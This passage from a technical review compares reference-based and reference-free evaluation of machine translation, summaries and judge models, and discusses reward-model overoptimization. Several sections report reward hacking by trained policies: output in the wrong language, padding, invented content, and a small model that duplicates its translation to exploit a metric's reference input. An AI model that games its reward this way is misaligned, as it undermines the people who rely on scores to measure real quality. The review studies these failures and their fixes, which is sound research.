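ACES, the collection of test translations from which they drew their examples, comes closer. *Machine Translation Meta Evaluation through Translation Accuracy Challenge Sets* (Moghe, Fazla and colleagues, 2025) describes 36,476 examples, each with a correct and an incorrect translation. In some, the source gives a detail that the reference lacks. For instance, the source might show that a baker is a woman, while the reference uses a word that fits either sex. The correct translation then includes a detail that is missing from the reference, much as the Sunday exception was.

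On these examples, the best reference-based metric, XCOMET-Ensemble, averaged 0.522 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is about chance, which means it scored the correct translation higher about 76 times in 100. Its reference-free counterpart averaged 0.662, or about 83 in 100. MetricX-23 averaged 0.001 with references, while a version without them averaged 0.643. The weak metrics' choices were mostly systematic rather than random. Many consistently gave higher scores to one gender, or to the more common sense of a word, regardless of the source text.

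So some metrics that use a reference can reward a correct detail that the reference lacks. In these examples, both translations differ from the reference to a similar degree, so closeness and correctness don't conflict. They do in another ACES test, where the reference reads "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album." The incorrect translation repeats it with "Garza" in place of "Madonna", and the correct one reads "The record was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though." As Moghe and colleagues moved the incorrect version closer to the reference and the correct one further away, the accuracy of reference-based metrics fell much more steeply than that of reference-free ones. A near-copy with a serious error can therefore score higher than a correct translation that uses different words.

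Kim and colleagues left the output unchanged and damaged the reference, using seven kinds of error based largely on those that raters had marked in WMT's references. When they appended a neighbouring sentence to the reference, adding material absent from the source, the output's MetricX-24 score worsened by 7.2 points out of 25 and its XCOMET-XXL score fell by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reversing the meaning of the reference's main verb worsened the scores by 1.2 points on MetricX and 0.07 on XCOMET.

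Kim and colleagues treat a lower score as correct because it shows that the metric responded to the damage. For a team worried that references will limit its system to human performance, the same drop unfairly penalizes an output for omitting a sentence that the source didn't contain. The paper's main finding, that no metric detects swapped names, is harder to interpret because the chrF score rose by an average of 43 points out of 100 after the swap. Changing the names alone is very unlikely to cause such a large increase.

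COMET thus scores outputs much as if none could be better than the reference, and the newer metrics do so to a lesser degree. But an added sentence or a reversed verb is a large error for a professional reference, so the penalty on an output that is only slightly better than a good reference has not been measured.

### The case for similarity

The peak that limits a similarity score also makes it hard to exploit. Suppose that quality q changes by at most k for each unit of distance from the reference. An output at distance d then satisfies

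q(r) − k·d ≤ q(y) ≤ q(r) + k·d.

A policy that pushes its distance d from the reference towards zero ends up about as good as the reference, and no better. Direct evaluation, which uses no reference, has no such known endpoint. When Kanojia and colleagues used reference-free scores to choose among candidate translations, a language checker flagged 154 of the 3,277 chosen documents as being in the wrong language, often fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. Nine of the flags were false alarms. Comparing the top three candidates with one another reduced the number of flagged documents to 87, but the problem remained because candidates in the same wrong language resemble each other.

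Real references better protect metrics from errors. Moghe and colleagues found that some reference-free metrics almost always scored an untranslated copy of the source above a real translation, an error that most reference-based metrics easily avoided. *Penalizing Length* (2025) reports that giving MetricX-24 a reference reduced its length bias but did not eliminate it. The reference plausibly helps by indicating how long a good translation should be.

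The guarantee depends on how good the measure of distance is. "The shop closes at nine" shares four of its five words with the reference but would lead customers to arrive when the shop is shut. In the inequality, such an error makes k very large. Learned metrics can also place very different texts close together. When Kim and colleagues replaced the reference with a translation into a third language, the output's chrF score fell by 40 points out of 100, but its MetricX-24 score worsened by only 0.8 out of 25. A metric that barely responds to a change of language in the reference may also miss the wrong language in the output. Moghe and colleagues found that reference-based metrics did perform poorly when the wrong language was closely related to the right one.

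Scoring by similarity is also inexpensive. BLEU and chrF need no model, and a team can reuse the references it has paid for with every new version of the policy. Similarity scores can also stay competitive, as they did on single segments in WMT's 2025 contest.

How informative closeness scores are depends mainly on how far the outputs fall short. Suppose every defect and every harmless difference in wording adds one unit of distance from the reference. An early output with ten defects and four harmless differences is at distance 14. If training removes five of the defects, the distance falls to nine, and the score rightly improves. Later, the policy might produce one output with a single defect and two harmless differences, at distance three, and another with no defects and six harmless differences, at distance six. The output with the defect would then get the better score because it is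 closer to the reference.

Freitag and colleagues saw this shift in real data. BLEU ranked the full field of 22 systems fairly well because the field included weak ones, but its agreement with human raters broke down among the best systems. Moghe and colleagues likewise call chrF extremely useful for poor translations, despite its low overall score on ACES. A team whose policy still makes many plain errors can therefore train towards the reference with little risk of holding the policy back. The risk grows as the remaining differences from the reference become mostly rewording and improvements, which may happen much sooner for product notices than for contracts.

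## Judging outputs directly and training against the score

A direct evaluator M(x, y) has no reference to define the top of its scale, so nobody knows in advance what its highest-scoring output will look like. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) use this point to argue against direct evaluation in general in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*.

Their argument starts from what a translation model does. It assigns a score to every possible output y for a source x, usually a probability, and then searches for the output with the highest score. A direct evaluator also assigns a score to every y for a given x. Anyone can therefore search it in the same way, for

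g(x) = the output y that maximizes M(x, y),

and so use the evaluator as a translator. Nobody can search a reference-based evaluator this way on a new sentence, which has no reference.

If a contest ranks systems by M's scores, g(x) is known in advance to be the winning output, and systems rank higher by getting better at searching for it. M also can't score anything above g(x). A translation that improves on g(x) has to differ from it and usually loses points for differing, much as a translation that improves on a human reference does. On this view, direct evaluation keeps the ceiling but sets it at the evaluator's favourite output instead of the human's answer.

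This argument proves that a top-scoring output exists but doesn't establish how good it is. A professional translator who rates translations against the source is also computing a function of x and y, and their favourite among all possible translations may well be better than anything they would write themselves. The argument's strength depends on how good g(x) is for real evaluators.

### Searching three evaluators for their favourite outputs

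Deutsch and colleagues ran the search on two translation evaluators and one for summaries.

| Evaluator | What the score measures | How they searched |
|---|---|---|
| Prism-src | the probability that a translation model gives the output | ran that translation model |
| COMET-QE | the human rating that a network predicts from source and output | took a strong system's best candidates and kept the top scorer |
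| QuestEval | how well the article and the summary answer questions generated from each other | added article sentences one at a time, choosing whichever raised the score most |

The searches produced the highest score in every language pair and on both summarization datasets. For German to English, the best entry in the 2019 WMT contest scored 0.347 on COMET-QE, while reranking one system's candidates achieved 0.478. But the outputs of these searches often scored average or worse on ROUGE and on BLEURT, a learned metric that uses a reference.

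One German sentence says that a man isn't ill but just has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* means both "tomcat" and "hangover". On a scale where scores closer to zero are better, Prism-src gave −1.6 to the human translation, which mentions a hangover, and −0.4 to "he has only one powerful cat".

The scores also tracked resemblance to g(x). When Deutsch and colleagues replaced the human reference with g(x) and measured each system's similarity to it, the results correlated with the systems' original scores at 0.95 for Prism-src and 0.92 for COMET-QE. This fits the claim that a direct evaluator works like a hidden reference. The correlation doesn't prove that the rankings were wrong, since good systems also resemble one another. Agrawal and colleagues had earlier checked whether this kind of similarity harmed Prism-src's rankings and found no harm.

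The weak point of these tests is how they measure quality. Nobody rated the searched outputs, because a fair comparison would have meant rating all the other systems' outputs again. Deutsch and colleagues relied on reference-based scores instead. When an evaluator scored a system above the human text, they counted that as bias because they considered the human text very likely better.

For the summaries, that assumption was probably wrong. Both datasets use the highlights from CNN and the Daily Mail as references. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people rate summaries on a seven-point scale. The highlights averaged 5.54, while the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. The opening sentences were longer, but they still scored slightly higher after a correction for length. The researchers then read 20 cases where raters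 had strongly preferred the opening. In 13 the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information that wasn't in the article. QuestEval scored nearly all systems above these references, and those scores may often have been right. A low ROUGE score is also poor evidence that a summary made of article sentences is bad.

In translation, the assumption was safer for the systems of 2019 than it is today, when several systems outscore the human reference in many language pairs. This does not affect the cat example, because anyone who reads German can see the mistake without a reference. The tests therefore show that a search can find confident errors in a direct evaluator, but not how often it finds errors rather than real improvements.

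### What selection gains, and when it backfires

We can quantify that with the earlier selection model. Quality q and error e are again independent and normal with standard deviation one, but the team now keeps the highest-scoring of 100 outputs.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The score's standard deviation is √2, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. To find how much of that is quality, we can use a rule from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. With both means at zero,

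expected q, given a score of m = m · σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q and σ_e are the standard deviations of quality and error. Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's expected quality is about 1.77.

A policy that learns to reproduce the reference perfectly is only as good as the reference. Copying therefore beats selection only if the reference lies more than 1.77 standard deviations above the policy's original average, which would make it better than about 96% of the policy's original outputs. If the reference is no better than that average, copying gains nothing, while selection still gains 1.77 standard deviations, or 0.79 if the evaluator's errors have three times the spread of true quality. On these assumptions, selecting with a noisy direct evaluator beats imitation well before the policy reaches the human level.

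Both assumptions can fail. Errors may be correlated with quality, as when an evaluator overrates padding, which makes a translation worse. With a correlation of −0.5 and equal spreads, the gain falls from 1.77 to 1.25. If the errors have twice the spread of quality and the correlation is −0.6, the best of 100 has an expected quality of −0.31, below that of an output picked at random. An ordinary agreement test would expose that evaluator, because its scores would correlate slightly negatively with the human ratings. An error that is the same for every candidate translation of a sentence does no harm here, because it doesn't change their order.

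Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one output in 100 has a true quality of −3, but the evaluator misses its flaw and scores it above every normal output.

| Outputs sampled | Winner's quality, normal errors | Chance that the sample contains the flaw | Winner's quality with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 |
| 8 | 1.01 | 8% | 0.70 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 63% | −1.25 |
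| 1,000 | 2.29 | almost 100% | −3.00 |

If the evaluator has the flaw, selection helps at first but then does serious damage, and at 100 samples an average reference would be a better target. Yet a test on 200 rated outputs would include only about two flawed ones, too few to change the agreement figure much. In a less extreme case, large errors are independent of quality but much more common than a normal distribution allows. The highest scores then come mostly from error, and the expected quality of the selected output falls back towards the policy's average.

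So the choice between imitating references and optimizing a direct score depends more on the evaluator's worst mistakes than on its average accuracy. It also depends on how hard the team searches for high-scoring outputs.

### Summaries optimized past their references

Stiennon and colleagues made the clearest early comparison with human raters, using Reddit posts that included the posters' own short summaries. They asked people which of two summaries of a post was better and trained a reward model on the answers. The model was given the post and one summary, without a reference summary. The researchers then trained a policy to score higher under the reward model, with a KL penalty.

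People preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to reference summaries written by Reddit users 61% of the time. For a model ten times that size, trained only to imitate the references, the figure was 43%. Longer summaries explained part of the advantage, but after a correction for length, people still preferred a larger trained policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time. Training against a score computed without references had therefore produced better summaries than the references, at least where these came from ordinary Reddit users.

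The same researchers compared the reward model with ROUGE as a target. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from one imitation-trained model, kept the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model, and had people compare the winners with the references. As the number of samples grew, quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model, and then fell much faster. ROUGE also became less informative as summaries improved. It agreed with raters on about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained models, but on pairs from the policy trained on human feedback it agreed on only about 50%, which is chance, compared with 62% for the reward models.

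This is good evidence against ROUGE but weaker evidence against using references. The reward model didn't use a reference, but it was also trained on thousands of hours of human judgments, whereas ROUGE only counts overlapping words. A fairer comparison would have been with a learned metric that took both the post and a reference as input.

Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies progressively harder against an earlier version of the reward model. The summaries improved with light optimization and then got worse, until higher scores corresponded to lower human preference. One known error was a bias toward longer summaries. When an editor had improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

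### Where the curve turns

Human ratings are too expensive to collect at every stage of such an experiment, so Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then tracked the gold score while optimizing for the smaller models' scores.

They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL distance between the optimized policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection, that distance is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.9 at n = 100 and only 3.2 at n = 60,000. The gold score followed

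- d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, true quality peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, although the small model's score is still rising. The formula fitted on samples of up to 1,000 correctly predicted what happened up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues point out that quality keeps rising in the normal-error model, so the fall in these curves means at least one of the model's assumptions is wrong. Larger reward models and more labels raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion from the same reward model, yet both peaked at almost the same distance. This suggests that a stronger policy has less to gain from a fixed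 evaluator and no extra safety margin.

In these experiments, a KL penalty, the usual way to keep a model close to its starting point, had much the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

More human comparisons would seem the natural remedy, but the returns fall off steeply. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat training as a choice among normally distributed options on the basis of comparisons. They prove that the gain in true quality can't exceed

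σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pc)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the KL distance allowed, c is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. Whichever is smaller, K or the logarithm, sets the limit. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about 37%.

Their experiments covered the same range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of up to 4 billion. The best gain grew roughly with the square root of log c, as predicted, even after the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the labels. This suggests that a team should increase the allowed distance K with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going further risks overoptimization without raising the limit.

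The theory assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance. It doesn't cover a team that keeps collecting ratings on the policy's newest outputs, where new errors are most likely to appear. Neither set of curves came from experiments with human judges, so they are better evidence of the general pattern than of when a particular project should stop optimizing.

### Translations in the wrong language

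Machine translation provides an example of these rare, large errors. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used quality estimation (QE) models as the training target. The policy generated eight translations of each source sentence, the QE model picked the best, and the policy was trained on that one. This process needs no human translations.

In three of the four main settings, the QE score rose while translation quality fell. The errors were crude. For a Chinese heading meaning "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", the correct English translation scored 2.84, while one that added five invented rules scored 5.60 and one in German, the wrong language, scored 4.58. Such outputs were rare at first, but each time one scored highest, the policy trained on it and produced more of them.

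He and colleagues fixed much of this with two rules. A translation could not win if its length was out of proportion to the source or a language detector found the wrong language. In the worst case, a multilingual model working between Ukrainian, Czech and English, plain QE training cut the BLEURT score from 59.4 to 41.4. Training with the rules raised it to 65.9 instead. Professional translators also compared a different model's translations between English and Chinese from before and after training with the rules. They judged the new version at least as good in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English.

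COMET's score did not reflect the damage in that worst case. It rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT collapsed, even though COMET uses a human reference. He et al. suspect that COMET shares weaknesses with the QE model used for training, which belongs to the same family. Checking a policy with a metric closely related to its training target can therefore hide the errors that training has amplified, even if the metric uses references.

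Newer evaluators haven't removed the problem. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, trained an 8-billion-parameter translation model on scores from MetricX-24, which judged each translation against the source alone. After training, 92.43% of the model's translations were in the wrong language. The metric also rewarded padding. For an English sentence about safety in gymnastics that was meant to be translated into Chinese, a fluent Korean translation scored −2.36, where zero is the best possible score. A Chinese translation with an added clause about athletes not having to worry about safety scored −2.05.

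A much smaller model learned a stranger exploit, writing its translation twice in every output. MetricX-24 can accept a reference after the translation, and it apparently treated the second copy as a perfectly matching reference. The larger models did not do this. A hybrid evaluator can therefore be exploited through its reference input even when no reference is supplied.

Liu and colleagues added two checks. Any output in the wrong language gets −25, the worst score. Otherwise, the reward is the MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score, which is based on pairs of words with similar meanings in the source and the translation. The alignment score simplifies to 2a/(s + t), where a is the number of pairs, s the number of source words and t the number of translated words. It falls when the translation omits or adds words.

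The French shop sign has nine words. The complete eight-word translation might yield seven pairs and a score of 0.82, while the five-word version that omits the Sunday exception would yield five pairs and a score of 0.71. Multiplied by 20, the difference is about two points in favor of the complete version, which is a useful correction on a 25-point scale.

| | Before training | MetricX only | With language check | With both checks | Human reference |
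|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | 7.67% | 92.43% | 3.96% | 4.44% | 0% |
| Average length in tokens | 83.0 | 40.0 | 79.1 | 65.2 | 62.0 |
| spBLEU, out of seven test languages | 15.7 | 1.5 | 12.4 | 18.1 | – |
| XCOMET, same translations | 65.7 | 0.01 | 70.8 | 70.3 | – |

XCOMET gave its best score to the model with only the language check, even though that model's translations were much too long. spBLEU, a multilingual version of BLEU, revealed the padding. Liu and colleagues also used spBLEU to choose the weight of 20, since the learned metrics gave higher scores at smaller weights. The training reward thus did not use human references, but they were still useful for checking it. spBLEU is a crude score, but it worked for this purpose because its weaknesses were different from those of the training target.

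People confirmed the improvement. They preferred the model trained with both checks in 42% of pairs from Azerbaijani to Portuguese and called 34% equal. From English to Kannada, they preferred it in 51% and called 39% equal. But the researchers chose these language directions because the model was weak in them, so the results provide little evidence about training a translator that already outperforms its references.

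The checks catch only the errors they were designed to detect. "Powerful cat" matches the German word for word, so word alignment would probably let it through, and might even favour it over a correct but freer translation. He et al. note that their rules miss invented content of a plausible length, and that language detectors are unreliable for languages with very little text.

A contest result suggests how far scores and quality can diverge even when the translations aren't obviously broken. Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic rankings at WMT in 2025 in all but one language pair, but Kocmi and colleagues report that human raters placed it considerably lower than the top systems. It still reached the winning group in 10 language pairs in the category that restricts training data, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the automatic rankings had placed behind it almost everywhere, beat all other systems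 in 14. The gap between the automatic and human rankings looks like overoptimization, although the rankings alone aren't enough to tell whether training, selection among candidates or something else caused it.

### Judges that report how sure they are

Another remedy is to make the evaluator's score reflect its uncertainty. A score is calibrated if, among answers that receive 0.8, about 80% are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested this on mathematics, where a direct judge can be compared with an answer key. Unlike most references, an answer key doesn't impose a ceiling, because no final answer can be better than the correct one. The comparison therefore shows what a direct judge loses by working without a reference.

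Their judge takes a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. They ask the question with the options in both orders and average the results, to remove any bias towards the option listed first. A two-parameter formula, fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then corrects the probabilities. During training, the judge has no access to the right answer.

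On the full set of training problems, training with the judge's scores worked as well as training with the answer key. A small policy's accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with the judge and to 76.9% with the key. Random rewards gave 72.8%, so the gain came from the judge's scores and not merely from more training. The policy showed no sign of exploiting the judge, as the judge's average score stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout.

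The result was worse when training used only the 1,758 hard problems that the starting policy had solved in at most three of eight attempts, with 74.1% for the judge and 75.3% for the key. The difference isn't statistically significant, and each figure comes from a single training run, but the judge's scores may explain it. On average, the judge gave answers to these problems a 28% chance of being correct, when only 17% were. Including partial credit for sound steps, correct answers earned 0.73 and wrong ones 0.41, a much weaker signal than the key's 1 and 0.

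Calibration can also leave the choice of winner unchanged. In the selection model, halving every score would calibrate the evaluator perfectly. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates would then have an expected score of 1.77, which is its true expected quality. The team would no longer overestimate the winner, but it would still pick the same one. Calibration helps more when a team compares scores across different problems or wants to know whether any candidate is good enough to use.

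The judge's calibration also has to hold for the outputs it is scoring. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest recalibrating on about a hundred labelled hard answers. When they tried the equivalent on code, 100 labels reduced the average gap between stated and actual accuracy from 14 percentage points to 9. But such labels become harder to supply as the problems get harder. The judge, which their company built, has about 15 times as many parameters as the policy it trained, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the policy is as capable as its judge.

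## Giving a judge model or metric a reference to read

Giving a judge model a reference answer makes some of its judgments much more accurate and others worse. A correct answer could help a judge that can't solve the problem itself, since such a judge is poorly equipped to check someone else's solution. Unlike a similarity formula, a judge could in principle also recognise when an output is better than the reference.

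### Ranking systems and ranking single translations

In WMT's 2025 evaluation contest, judge models led at ranking systems, but three simple reference-based metrics, chrF, YiSi-1 and BERTScore, beat them on single segments. YiSi-1 and BERTScore use a language model to turn each word into a vector, then match each word in the output to the most similar word in the reference.

Lavie and colleagues measured the two abilities differently. For systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how strongly the human ratings support one system over another with how strongly the evaluator's scores do, for each pair of systems. The closer the two are, the higher the evaluator scores. For segments, they compared only translations of the same source and counted how often the evaluator and the rater agreed on which was better, or that the two were equal. Score differences below a threshold counted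 as ties. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references.

| Evaluator | Reads a reference | Ranking systems | Ranking single segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER, without reference | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| TASER, with reference | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
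| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |

Averaging may explain part of the contrast. Suppose one system's translations are three points better than another's on a 100-point scale, and a judge's score for each translation has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 points. On a single pair, the judge picks the better translation about 54% of the time. Over 400 segments, the random error in the average difference shrinks to 1.4 points, and the judge ranks the two systems correctly about 98% of the time. Averaging helps much less when a metric is consistently biased towards the reference's wording, because it doesn't remove that bias.

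The organisers offer other possible reasons for the simple metrics' success. They had deliberately chosen difficult texts, the segments were paragraphs rather than sentences, each language had fewer segments than in earlier years, and translation quality varied more widely. They also checked whether soft pairwise accuracy was responsible, but a plain count of correctly ordered systems gave almost the same ranking.

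Removing the translation systems that developers might have tuned to automatic metrics raised COMET's system-level score from 0.709 to 0.770 but barely changed chrF's. So chrF led COMET at ranking systems partly because hardly anyone optimizes for chrF any more.

Best-of-n selection and many training methods compare outputs for the same source, so the last column matters more for them. None of its scores are impressive. A control metric given only the translation, without the source or a reference, scored 0.494 on segments, slightly above GPT-4.1.

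These results don't isolate the effect of a reference, because the simple metrics all had one and the general judge models didn't. TASER, which prompts OpenAI's reasoning model o3, allows a closer comparison. Its version with references scored 0.050 higher on segments and 0.013 higher on systems than its version without. But the version with references also scored 0.035 higher on segments in the two language pairs for which the organisers supplied no references, so part of its advantage probably comes from something other than the references.

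The benefit also depends on how good the reference is. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which raters ranked the human reference alone in first place with three in which many systems had beaten it. The system-level scores of YiSi-1, chrF and BLEU were 0.15 to 0.16 lower in the second group, and COMET's was 0.04 lower. Several judge models that read no reference scored higher in the second group, by as much as 0.20, although GPT-4.1 scored 0.03 lower. The two groups contain different languages, which may explain some of these differences. Still, we would expect this pattern if closeness to the reference stops being informative once systems surpass it.

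### What MetricX gains from a reference

Google's entries to the same contest come closer to a controlled experiment. Juraska and colleagues trained three versions of MetricX-25 that differed only in how often their training examples included references: always, never or sometimes (the hybrid).

| Segment-level accuracy on 2024 data | Never (QE) | Always | Sometimes, tested with references |
|---|---|---|---|
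| English to German | 55.0% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| English to Spanish | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.1% |
| Japanese to Chinese | 57.2% | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| Average of nine other pairs | 54.3% | 55.1% | 54.9% |

References added about a point at most, and made no difference in Spanish. The researchers had the resources for only one training run per version, so the smallest differences may be chance. The gain in ranking systems was a little larger across the nine other language pairs, from 84.9% to 87.1%. Some of the contest's test data had no references, so Juraska and colleagues made the hybrid their main entry, even though the version that is always given a reference was slightly more accurate.

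The gain is plausibly small because the underlying model, Gemma 3, already handles these languages well, so a reference adds little that the model couldn't work out from the source. A team with a strong multilingual metric loses very little measured accuracy by dropping references, at least for translations like those in the test data.

### References written by a stronger model

Weaker evaluators have more to gain from a reference. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight judge models on five datasets of instructions. Each instruction came with two candidate outputs and a human verdict on which was better. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges, wrote the references. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

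| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reference, the researchers' own prompt | 73.7% |
| Reference merely added, two earlier prompts | 74.0% and 74.8% |
| Pick the output more similar to the reference | 77.7% |
| Guided use of the reference | 79.1% |

The guided prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct. It includes instructions to check facts against the reference, consider how closely each output matches it, and discourage content that goes beyond it. The gains were mostly among weak judges. Mistral 7B rose from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 14B fell by about a point.

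Choosing the output more similar to the reference was enough to gain 4 of the 5.4 points. Much of the benefit therefore came from imitating GPT-4o, which works well as long as GPT-4o's answer is better than both candidates. When GPT-4o judged with its own references, the guided prompt raised its accuracy only from 86.8% to 87.6%, and the similarity prompt lowered it to 84.6%.

The instruction to discourage extra content is also a problem when the goal is to surpass the reference. If a reference answer about a medicine omits a dangerous interaction, this criterion counts against an output that adds the warning, even though that output is better. The judge may still reward the warning, since the prompt also includes factual accuracy and following the instruction as criteria. Shi and colleagues did not separately test outputs that were better than their references.

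They did test the guided judges as a training signal. They first trained two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to imitate 60,000 answers by DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $40 to generate. Each model then wrote five answers to every instruction and judged all ten pairs itself. The researchers then trained it to prefer the best answer to the worst. The scores below come from two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge model compares the answers with GPT-4's.

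| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Then ROUGE against the reference | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| Then self-judging, no reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Then self-judging, guided by the reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Then a separate reward model, no reference | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

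Guided judging beat judging without a reference by 2.3 to 5.6 points, and both did far better than ROUGE. So a reference is more useful to a judge model than to a word-overlap metric. The separate reward model did about as well without reading references, but training it required preference data.

DeepSeek-V3, which wrote the references, scored 84.8 on AlpacaEval and 94.9 on Arena-Hard, and every trained model scored well below it. The experiment is good evidence that references help a policy catch up with a stronger model, but it can't show what would happen once the policy matched that model.

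### References that are wrong, or no better than the judge

Shi and colleagues also tried references from weaker models. On four of the datasets, Llama 3.1 70B judged 83.2% of pairs correctly without a reference, 83.4% with references from a model a tenth of its size, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. On average, the weak references did no measurable harm but helped very little.

For stronger judges, the researchers had an expert correct 23 of GPT-4o's references in a set of deliberately misleading comparisons. GPT-4o's accuracy with the guided prompt rose from 86.8% to 88.4%. Part of that gain was to be expected, because the researchers had picked cases that GPT-4o had got wrong with its own reference, so its accuracy on them had little room to fall. But Llama 3.1 70B also improved, from 82.8% to 84.6%, and the researchers hadn't used its errors to choose the cases.

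Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Labels* that correct references matter most on questions the judge can't answer itself. A judge can do badly on these even when it agrees well with people overall. Their remedy is to give the judge a correct reference written by a person. With better references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4o did with synthetic references.

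It costs less to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that this made judges much better at catching wrong answers when their own answer was right. When their own answer was wrong, they performed worse, since they could penalize a correct answer for disagreeing with it. Self-made references are therefore least reliable on problems that are hard for the judge, where a good reference would help most.

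A judge's response to a wrong reference depends on how closely it follows instructions. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with false ones and told 13 judge models to grade against them. In one example, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with someone who had nothing to do with football. If the reference is Lehmann, a judge that follows it should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon".

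Many judges didn't follow the reference answer when it was replaced with a different one. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because judges rejected answers that matched it. With plausible replacements, it fell only to 77.1%. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was consistent with the judge's own knowledge, so the judges evidently could do the task but relied on that knowledge over the reference. Adding detailed instructions and step-by-step reasoning to the prompt didn't solve the problem. GPT-5's accuracy, however, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

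Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge ignores the reference. That is right when the reference is newer than the judge's training data, as with a recent election result. But when the reference is wrong, ignoring it keeps a correct answer from being marked wrong. GPT-5 follows the reference so closely that it would usually fail a correct answer if the key were wrong. A team using judges like that has to check its references more carefully, because the judge won't correct them.

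### The only right answer, or one of many

The clearest evidence that a reference can do harm comes from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), which changed only what the judge could read. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for factual errors in 632 sentences, about half of them faulty, from machine-written news summaries. It also judged answers to factual questions, with a passage of supporting knowledge as the source. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.

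| Judge also reads | Summaries, balanced accuracy | Correct summary sentences flagged | Question answering, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 80% | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 85% | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 31% | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 70% | about 0.90 |

On summaries, a reference alone helped no more than giving the judge neither text, and adding one to the article undid most of the article's benefit. The judge found 93% of the errors with both texts and 84% with the article alone, but with both it also wrongly flagged more than twice as many correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues think this happens because summaries leave things out. If an article reports a council's vote and its cost estimate, and the reference mentions only the vote, a true sentence about the cost has no support in the reference. The judge could find the support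 in the article, but their interpretation is that it relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one. This is consistent with how COMET relies on its reference even when it has the source.

On questions with one correct answer, the reference helped the judge more than the source did. Part of that advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, which makes the match easy to spot. Wrong answers give a fairer comparison, and the judge caught 88% of them with the reference and 85% with the source.

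Kumar and colleagues conclude that a reference helps a judge when only one answer can be right, and harms it when the reference is only one of many acceptable outputs. The first claim is well supported. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 judge models match responses to a known correct answer, and 27 of them agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Some of these judges were small and fairly old, and the result shows that matching is easy. It doesn't show that the answer keys were right, because the graders used the same ones.

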